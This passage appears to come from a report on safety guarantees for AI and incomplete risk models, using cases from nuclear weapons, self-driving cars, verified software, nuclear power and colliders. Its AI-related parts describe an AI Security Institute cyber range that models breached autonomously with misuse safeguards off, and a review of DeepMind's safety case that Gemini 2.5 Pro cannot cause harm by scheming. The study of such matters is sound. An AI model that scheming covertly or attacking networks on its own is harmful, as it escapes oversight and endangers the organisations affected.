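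In the usual explanation, the designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as contributing nothing. But lithium-7 also produced tritium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a version of this account. If it is right, the designers included lithium-7 in their calculation but ruled out what it did, which is like setting the probability of a line trip in calm weather to zero.

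Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false and point out that physicists in the 1940s and 1950s were already interested in how fast neutrons form tritium from both kinds of lithium. Two reports from Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the bomb, are consistent with people knowing of the reaction but not how strong it was. Thomas (1954) wrote *Determination of the 14-MeV Li7(n,n'a)T Cross Section*, which reports a measurement of how readily lithium-7 reacts in this way, four months after the test. In *An Integral Experiment to Measure the Tritium Production from 7Li*, Wyman recalls Thomas suggesting in 1954 that the reaction might produce measurable amounts of tritium. Wyman had already made an exploratory measurement of it with neutrons from fission.

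Neither report gives the numbers the bomb's designers used. The designers may have ignored the reaction, underestimated it, or made a different error. Castle Bravo is good evidence that a result can be almost twice the upper end of the range experts stated, but it is poor evidence about events outside an ontology. The designers may have included the reaction and underestimated its strength, which would be an ordinary numerical error.

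### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, and its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. That was early enough for the car to stop.

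Uber's software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and switched between these several times, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its class, and discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the class changed. It therefore failed to detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and Herzberg was not near a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited another second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary braking.

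The software could represent pedestrians and stretches of road without a crosswalk, but it did not allow for a pedestrian crossing where there was no crosswalk. As with the line trip in calm weather, the developers had included the parts of the event but excluded the combination. Anyone who had checked the combinations would have found it. Uber later reran the crash in simulation with revised software, and the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

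The omission did not decide the outcome on its own. The board found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. No one had calculated a risk bound, and the case concerns the car's own model, which it used to predict what other road users would do.

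### Flaws in verified software

Software proofs are a cleaner test because researchers write down their assumptions. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 Wi-Fi handshake. They showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which resets a counter. The encryption is secure only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. Once values repeat, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic and, with certain types of encryption, forge it.

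The 2005 theorems are still true. The attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side during the handshake. But the model had no variable for whether or when a device installs the key, so it couldn't represent an attack that consisted of installing the key twice. Jakob Jonsson had separately proved in 2002 that the encryption method was secure as long as the counter never repeated. Both proofs were sound, but neither covered the installation of the key between the handshake and encryption.

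Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger filled this gap in 2020 with a model that includes the counter and the installation of keys. The model is detailed enough to reveal the KRACK attacks, and they used it to prove the repaired standard secure. They knew which variables to add because Vanhoef and Piessens had already found the attack.

KRACK is a single case, chosen because the proof turned out not to be enough. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) provide more informative evidence in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They searched for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several computers, which is notoriously hard to get right when messages go missing or machines crash. Each came with a computer-checked proof.

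The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the thin, mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could have led the tools to accept an incorrect program. The other two were in specifications. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. They searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular.

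Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Three examples match the three grid omissions:

- Chapar used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data. Everyone in the field knows that networks duplicate messages, and the assumption excluded it, like demand above 600 megawatts.
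- Verdi's server assumed that reading from the network once would return a client's whole request. Sometimes only part of the request had arrived, and the server crashed. "Request received" covered two different conditions, as "line holds" did for the corroded joint.
- If one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the computer in charge ran out of a type of working memory and crashed while preparing to send the missing requests. The crash happened in code generated from a verified program. The proof had no variable for memory, as the grid model had none for batteries.

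One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require its server to carry out each request only once. Computers often resend a request when they get no reply, so a server should recognise duplicates and not carry them out again. IronFleet's server did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not think they had promised this guarantee.

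Fonseca and colleagues place only two of the 16 bugs in specifications, and most of the rest were in code that ran on the servers. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) is right that they were not bugs in the original protocols, but it describes them as bugs in the formal specifications and proofs. The location of the bugs affects the remedy, because testing found the partial requests and proving the same theorem more carefully would not have. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the places where verified and unverified parts meet, typically a few hundred lines of code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

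The sample is small, and the three systems were research prototypes. The researchers also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. The pattern is still encouraging for anyone looking for omissions, because the bugs clustered at the limits of what the proofs covered, and most of them involved facts about networks and disks that programmers already knew.

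### Verified systems that held up

Some verified systems have survived determined attempts to break them. The best-known is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on a computer can access. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

DARPA, the American military research agency, tested software of this kind in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards described the results in *The HACMS Program* (2017). The agency hired a "red team" of professional attackers, who easily took over an ordinary quadcopter drone. After researchers rebuilt the drone's software using formal methods, the red team could not break in, even with six weeks and the complete source code.

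A harder test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer ran seL4, which kept the parts of the system separate. The organisers gave the attackers full control of one part that was not essential for flight, but the attackers could not break out of that part or disrupt the rest of the aircraft.

Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, provide a comparison with more data. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr (2011) generated random programs, checked whether compilers translated them correctly, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found some early bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof. They found no mistranslation in the verified parts after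 the equivalent of about six years of testing on one processor.

These results are also a selected sample, since agencies and researchers like to publicise their successes. But they are evidence that a proof can be useful even when its model is incomplete. The proofs removed whole classes of bugs that were common in similar software, and the remaining gaps were narrow enough that skilled attackers missed them for weeks.

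The proofs about the seL4 kernel and the failed attacks on a helicopter running it do not show that the system had no gaps. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to carry out operations. The proofs do not cover leaks through timing, as seL4's developers had always said. The helicopter's attackers had been looking for mistakes in software, so their failure was no evidence about weaknesses in the processor.

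### The Zero Energy test

A failed attack is also weaker evidence that a system is secure when the attacker is less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, demonstrated this in late 2026 with a practice network called Zero Energy, which imitates the internal network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier practice networks. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

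The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. This work included threat modelling and an expert review of the security design, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on the subject, helped with the review.

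OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless found a complete route to its target in all 12 attempts, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. The newer model's median time was 15.4 hours, and its median cost was $168. The institute had not seen models do original security research in its practice networks before, and it had expected this network to stay difficult for some time.

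GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. If the institute had tested only that model, Zero Energy would have looked much like the helicopter, a carefully built system that a capable attacker could not break.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. As Thesis9 explains, the models effectively began with an attacker's foothold, though they had no login details. The next version will test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start inside it.

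That mistake was an omission of the corroded-joint kind. The designers considered only one condition, "the network is connected as planned", but the actual network was in another that looked the same to them. The route is harder to classify. Nobody had written a formal model of the network or calculated a risk bound, and because of the mistake, the results don't establish whether the models could have broken into the network as designed. The results show that expert reviewers can miss a way in that a machine then finds repeatedly.

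Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for whatever the developers forgot, so the probability *u* of an event outside the model can rise even if the system stays the same. Years without a successful attack are evidence about the attackers of those years, not necessarily about later ones. In this case, models released only months apart went from failing every time to succeeding every time.

### Predictions and accidents in nuclear power

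Nuclear engineers have calculated the risk of accidents for half a century, and reactors around the world have run long enough to compare the results with experience. A probabilistic risk assessment starts from a list of events that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe. For each one, the analysts list the equipment and people that have to respond correctly. They then multiply the probabilities along every path that ends with damage to the reactor's core and add up the paths. The total is the core-damage frequency, usually given per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. (Regulators know that the lists are incomplete and do not rely on this number alone.)

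The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full probabilistic assessment of reactor risk. It estimated the probability of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Less than four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had considered stuck valves, but it modelled too few of the ways operators could respond. It dealt mostly with operators failing to do something necessary, and much less with operators actively doing the wrong thing.

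The world's power reactors have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 figure applied to all of them, one would expect a single core-melt accident. The usual list has three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing at least as many as the record contains depends on how one counts them:

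| Method of counting | Number | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out Chernobyl | 2 | 26% |
| Count each accident once | 3 | 8% |
| Count each melted reactor | 5 | 0.4% |

People disagree about which accidents to count. Some leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design had dangerous features that Western reactors lacked. Counting every melted reactor treats the three at Fukushima as independent, although the same wave disabled them all. The count could also include smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Or it could cover only the United States, since the 1975 study examined two American plants. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the 1975 figure implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time.

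The accident record does not rule out a frequency of one in 20,000, but it is much harder to reconcile with one in 100,000, a figure more typical of later assessments. At that lower frequency, the probability of three or more accidents would have been about 0.1%. Suvrat Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record and concluded that the record rules them out with very high confidence.

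A common reply is that older failures are a poor guide to current plants because reactors improved after each accident. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette did find that the rate of costly accidents per reactor fell considerably after Chernobyl. But the same reply can be used to dismiss any evidence against a prediction. Risk assessments are supposed to account for careless operators, yet John Downer argued in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that after each disaster experts find reasons, such as a careless operator or an unusual design, why it does not count against their assessments in general.

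The data are also too sparse to settle the argument. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) estimated the worldwide risk of a core melt in the coming year with a method that gives more weight to recent experience, and Fukushima alone raised their estimate tenfold. Counting accidents also can't distinguish an event missing from the model from one whose probability was underestimated, because both lead to more accidents than predicted, so telling them apart requires examining the individual accidents.

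At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 its owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but it asked for further study instead of building higher defences. James Acton and Mark Hibbs cite such warnings in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) and argue that the company and its regulator fell short of international practice. On this account, the tsunami's height, like the demand of 630 megawatts, was a higher value of something the engineers already measured.

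At the time of the Fukushima accident, Japanese operators' risk assessments dealt mainly with failures that begin inside a plant, such as a broken pump, and they left tsunamis out of the core-damage frequency. Whether the tsunami was "unmodelled" or "underestimated" depends on whether "the model" means the calculation or everything the engineers knew. A regulator who relies on a calculated number has to use the first meaning, because the engineers' knowledge of tsunamis could have corrected the number only if someone had put it into the calculation.

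Other parts of the accident were harder to foresee. Analysts usually assessed one reactor at a time, as though its neighbours were running normally. Reactor 4 at Fukushima was shut down for maintenance and had no fuel in its core, so an analyst assessing that core would have found no risk of a meltdown. On the fourth day, its building exploded because hydrogen from the damaged reactor 3 had flowed in through ventilation pipes connected to a shared exhaust stack.

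## Reserving probability for the model being wrong

The simplest remedy for an incomplete model is for the developers to calculate the risk as before and then add a reserve probability for the model being wrong or incomplete. Even an analyst who never thought of the shared exhaust stack when assessing reactor 4 could have added something to the total for accidents missing from the list.

### Sound and unsound arguments

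Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how such a reserve affects very small risks. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors can make mistakes, so they have really calculated the probability of a catastrophe given that their argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the argument being sound and ¬*A* the argument being unsound. Then

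*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) · *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) · *P*(¬*A*)

where the upright bar means "given". The report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*). If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and an unsound argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the second term is one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the figure in the report.

An argument can allow for a mistake in one of its parts, for instance by proving the same point in two ways. But Ord and colleagues note that a further argument is needed to allow for a flaw in the whole, much as a probability model does not bound the probability of events outside its sample space.

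A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a figure of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so doubt almost always raises it. For larger risks the correction hardly matters, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. Even someone who is 90% sure that it is flawed, and that reported risks should be taken at face value, ought to raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

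Now suppose the grid developers put the chance that their safety argument is unsound at one in a thousand. If they assume the worst about that case, the probability of a blackout on a given day is at most

0.999 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 1/1,000

This has the same form as the earlier limit, (1 − *u*)*ε* + *u*, so the total cannot fall below the reserve. Cutting the certified risk to one in a billion would lower the total by only about a tenth of one percent.

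The floor depends as much on the chance of harm given an unsound argument as on the reserve itself. With the reserve fixed at one in a thousand, the totals are:

| Daily chance of a blackout if the argument is unsound | Total if the certified risk is 1 in a million | Total if the certified risk is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
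| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Even if the safety argument fails, a blackout is far from certain, because the controller was still built with care. If uncertified controllers of the same type cause a blackout about once in ten years, the daily chance is one in 3,650 and the total comes to only about 1.3 in a million. But this estimate may be too low for an AI system that searches its model for the cheapest plan. On the day of the battery fault, the controller had shut down a gas plant because the model showed no need for it. A system that searches harder will find more plans that look cheap because the model leaves out their dangers.

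### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, to estimate how often scientific arguments are unsound. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A 2007 statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

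The retraction rate for biomedical papers is a rough guide at best to how often safety arguments are flawed. Biomedical papers differ from safety arguments, more than a third of retractions do not stem from honest mistakes, and a paper can reason badly and still reach a true conclusion. But no plausible correction for these problems would bring a rate of one in a thousand close to one in a billion.

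A finer estimate splits the argument into three parts. The theories have to be adequate for the purpose (*T*), the model built from them has to be adequate (*M*), and the calculations have to be correct (*C*). If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) · *P*(*M* | *T*) · *P*(*C*)

Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts do better and suggest an error rate of one per thousand simple calculations.

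Machine-checked proofs can almost eliminate calculation mistakes, which is an advantage of guaranteed safe AI. How much this helps depends on how likely the theories and the model are to be inadequate. Suppose the grid developers' theories have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, their model 1 in 100, and their calculations a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 1.1% chance of being unsound, and perfect calculations would reduce this to 1.0%.

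A missing event is a failure of either the theory or the model. The battery fault is a model failure, since engineers understand batteries but left them out. Ord and colleagues' example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, in the version that Bates and Chadwick reject. For a failure of theory, they cite Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist who calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Kelvin could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it yet. Some geologists instead blame his error on another omission, the slow circulation of hot rock in the mantle.

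### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues used the decomposition to examine two particle colliders. Critics feared that a collider might make a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have always caused such collisions, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars.

A 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the estimate, but that also depends on the chance of disaster if there is a flaw. Multiplying the two chances gives more than two in a billion only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is above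 one in 1.5 million, and someone who doubts that dangerous strange matter can exist may think it is lower.

The argument did have a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound. The episode is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, though the conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true.

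For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society tolerates at most 1,000 expected deaths, *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) · *P*(¬*A*) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. Many physicists would probably find 0.15% absurdly high, but the safety report contained no argument for any figure.

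The report did rest on a better-constructed argument than its predecessor. The argument, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, begins with several physical theories that all imply that tiny black holes evaporate. If they don't evaporate, they should at least keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would then already have revealed any danger. If both claims are wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail only one time in a million, though arguments that share some physics are not fully independent.

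According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, because nobody could justify putting the chance of human error that low.

### Errors that accumulate over time

The collider calculation assumes the argument is either sound or unsound throughout. In the footnote described earlier, Dalrymple and colleagues instead assume that the model fails with probability at most *u* at each of *n* steps, which gives a guarantee of (1 − *u*)ⁿ.

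If *u* is one in a million, this is about 0.37 after a million steps. At one minute per step, that is just under two years. A 99% guarantee over the same period would need a *u* of about one in a hundred million.

The formula is correct if *u* is the chance that the model fails at a step given that it has held at every earlier one. If *u* is only the overall chance for each step taken separately, the answer depends on how the errors are related:

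- If the model is wrong at every step or at none, the guarantee is 99.9999%.
- If errors are independent, it is 37%.
- If every run of a million steps contains exactly one error, it is zero.

The model should count as "wrong" at a step only if a gap in it makes a difference at that step. The batteries are always missing from the grid model, so if any gap counted as an error, *u* would be 1. With this definition, the formula assumes that every such difference violates the specification. If only one in a thousand does, the 37% becomes 99.9%.

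Evidence for *u* is hard to find. A year of trouble-free operation is about half a million minutes, too few to establish a rate of one in a million even if the grid never changed. Experts have little practice at judging such small probabilities, and records of how similar models performed are scarce. The guarantee weakens by the right amount only if *u* is right, and the evidence for *u* will usually be much cruder than the proof.

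### What nuclear regulators do

Nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades and mostly do not quantify unknown risks. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). It calls uncertainty about risks that the assessment leaves out "completeness uncertainty".

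Some of these omissions are known. A plant's owner may have no model of earthquakes, or may leave out the effects of ageing because analysts have not agreed on how to include them. The owner can extend the model, or use a bounding analysis to show that even the worst credible outcome would hardly change the total. To be credible, an outcome must have a sound technical basis and be one that relevant experts could believe in, so a bounding analysis can't go beyond what those experts can imagine.

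According to the guidance, no analysis will help with unknown failure modes. It relies instead on safety margins, monitoring the plant's performance, and defence in depth, which means having several barriers so that no single failure causes an accident.

Defence in depth mainly reduces *P*(*X* | ¬*A*). The grid operator could install relays that disconnect a few districts whenever the grid's frequency drops too far, whatever the reason. If these stopped 99 out of 100 blackouts with unmodelled causes, a reserve of one in a thousand would add at most one in 100,000 to the total. No improvement to the proof could achieve as much. However, the barriers have to fail independently, and at Fukushima they did not.

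Under the guidance, the commission's staff would generally not audit an assessment if the calculated risk is below the limit by a factor of about ten or more, but they probably would if it is close to the limit. The factor of ten works a little like a reserve, but leaving out a hazard lowers the calculated risk and so makes an audit less likely. Staff do check that the model's scope suits the decision, which can reveal a missing earthquake analysis but not a hazard that neither side has thought of.

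*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives inspectors another option where knowledge of the risk is uncertain, which is to concentrate on the hazard. For the grid, this would mean asking how many people could lose power at once, and for how long, before asking how likely such an outage is.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

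AI developers have no comparable rules. Some now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) points out that a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" leaves open how sure one should be of it. The paper compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 95% of the time. That 95% is the forecaster's reliability, which corresponds to *P*(*A*) and is separate from any probability in the forecast itself.

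Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in a small part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part has seven components, all of which must hold. For 95% confidence in the whole part, each component needs about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding up seven doubts of 0.7% gives almost the same answer and works even if the components are not independent. The researchers suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially in judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. Even 95% confidence leaves a one-in-twenty chance that this part is wrong. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would require about 99.986% confidence in each component.

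To make the estimates reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining a panel's judgements. This should make it easier for outsiders to check how an estimate was produced, but the estimate could still be wrong, for instance if the models are similar and all overlook the same possibility.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what a search for omissions can find in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company said the model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and that it lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day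 a week on the case for three months.

The company had argued that severe harm requires stealth because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers found counterexamples that involved no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update is well above it, and that update closely resembles the invented battery fault.

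The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Without knowing that, nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of harm if the argument fails. The reviewers added that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the case, so confidence in the case should decline over time.

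Neither team got much from the numbers. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case. When two of the reviewers used a formal method to weigh DeepMind's evidence, they valued the exercise but found its outputs "not directly useful".

### Reserves based on track records

Basing the reserve on how far past predictions fell short is better than picking a number such as one in a thousand, which is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. Omitting the reserve does not avoid this objection, because it amounts to choosing zero, the hardest value to defend.

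*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a paper funded by NASA, reserves probability for risks that a model omits or underestimates. Predictions of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew had ranged from one in 35 to one in 10,000 per flight. An analysis with hindsight put the risk on the first flight at one in 12. Just before the Challenger disaster on the 25th flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found with the knowledge of the time. Among early launch rockets, total risk was about ten times known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, about three times for the American Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.

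Benjamin and colleagues turned these ratios into guidelines. The margin for unknown and underappreciated risks is a multiple of the calculated risk:

| Circumstances | Margin |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelling off | 0 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 1 |
| New technology or tightly linked parts, significant time pressure, safety still ahead | About 2 |
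| The same, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| Extreme time pressure and technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 |

With a margin of 4, the grid's one in a million becomes five in a million, which is far below the one in a thousand from the earlier calculation. The methods differ because a multiple shrinks with the calculated risk, whereas a fixed reserve doesn't. Benjamin and colleagues defend the multiple by arguing that fixes for known dangers often protect against unknown ones. For example, after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because foam had damaged its wing, NASA began photographing each shuttle in orbit, which could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

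They add that this fails when a fix addresses only one known scenario, such as a tighter proof about storms and line trips. That proof reduces the certified risk but not the risk from the batteries, so it should not reduce the reserve. The data also come from rockets that failed about one time in eleven and reactors with a predicted risk of one in 20,000 per year, so the same multiples may not hold at one in a million.

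A margin of zero also looks too small for mature systems. The shuttle had flown more than 87 times when NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, following an order to stop using Freon. More debris then hit the shuttle, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. A software update could similarly raise the risk from a grid controller that has worked well for years.

### Comparing designs and choosing the number

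A large reserve can also hide the differences between designs. If two controllers have certified risks of one in a million and one in a billion, adding a reserve of one in a thousand to each makes their total risks almost identical. The second controller is still ranked as safer, however, and if the reserve is about right, the difference between them is unimportant.

Two designs often deserve different reserves. Suppose a simple controller has a certified risk of one in 100,000 and a reserve of one in 10,000, while a complicated rival has a certified risk of one in a billion and a reserve of one in a thousand. If every failure of the argument leads to a blackout, the simple controller's total risk is about nine times lower, but a regulator who compared only the certified risks would choose the complicated one.

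Too much caution also causes problems. Drouin and colleagues warn that a conservative model of one risk can hide other risks that matter to a decision. This is a good reason to report the calculated risk and the reserve separately. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, describes over-conservatism as relatively common and lists bloated documents and excessive costs among its symptoms.

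A fair comparison between a grid controller and the existing one gives both a reserve, because the existing controller and its human operators also face events that nobody has modelled. Without such a comparison, reserves taken to an extreme might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel so neatly for a grid controller.

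The objection that developers will choose whatever reserve suits them is harder to answer. A developer who needs a total below one in a million can pick a reserve of one in ten million, and nothing in the model can be used to show that this is too small. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and Barrett and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company. A regulator could also fix reserves by type of project, as in the NASA-funded guidelines, which penalise rushed work. But somebody would still have to judge whether a company really puts safety ahead of its schedule, because the company will always claim that it does.

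If a regulator reserves a probability of one in a thousand for the safety argument being unsound and still requires a total risk of at most one in a million, a proof alone cannot meet the requirement. Even with a certified risk of zero, the controller would pass only if the daily chance of a blackout, given an unsound argument, were at most one in a thousand. The developers would have to support that figure with tests of the relays and backup supplies.

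## The catch-all hypothesis and learning of new possibilities

In Bayesian terms, a reserve probability is the probability of the catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can reason with such a hypothesis, and what should happen to its probability when someone thinks of a new possibility.

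One reason to include a catch-all is that the probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete. The British statistician George Barnard made this point to the American Bayesian Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Barnard thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Adding "or something else" completes the list. Nobody can give the battery fault in particular a probability before thinking of it, but anyone can understand the claim that something unlisted is true and have a view on how likely that is.

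### The likelihood problem

Abner Shimony, an American physicist and philosopher, developed the idea in a 1970 essay, "Scientific Inference". Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990) explains the reasoning. Theories that serious scientists propose sometimes succeed, so they deserve more than a negligible probability. But science is hard, and scientists have often had to choose between theories before anyone had thought of the one that eventually won. Explicit theories should therefore start with fairly low probabilities and the catch-all with a fairly high one. Shimony did not want to give the catch-all an exact probability.

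Even an exact number would not be enough. To update on evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem also needs each hypothesis's likelihood, which is the probability of *E* if that hypothesis is true. With two explicit hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and a catch-all *C*, the new probability of *H*₁ is

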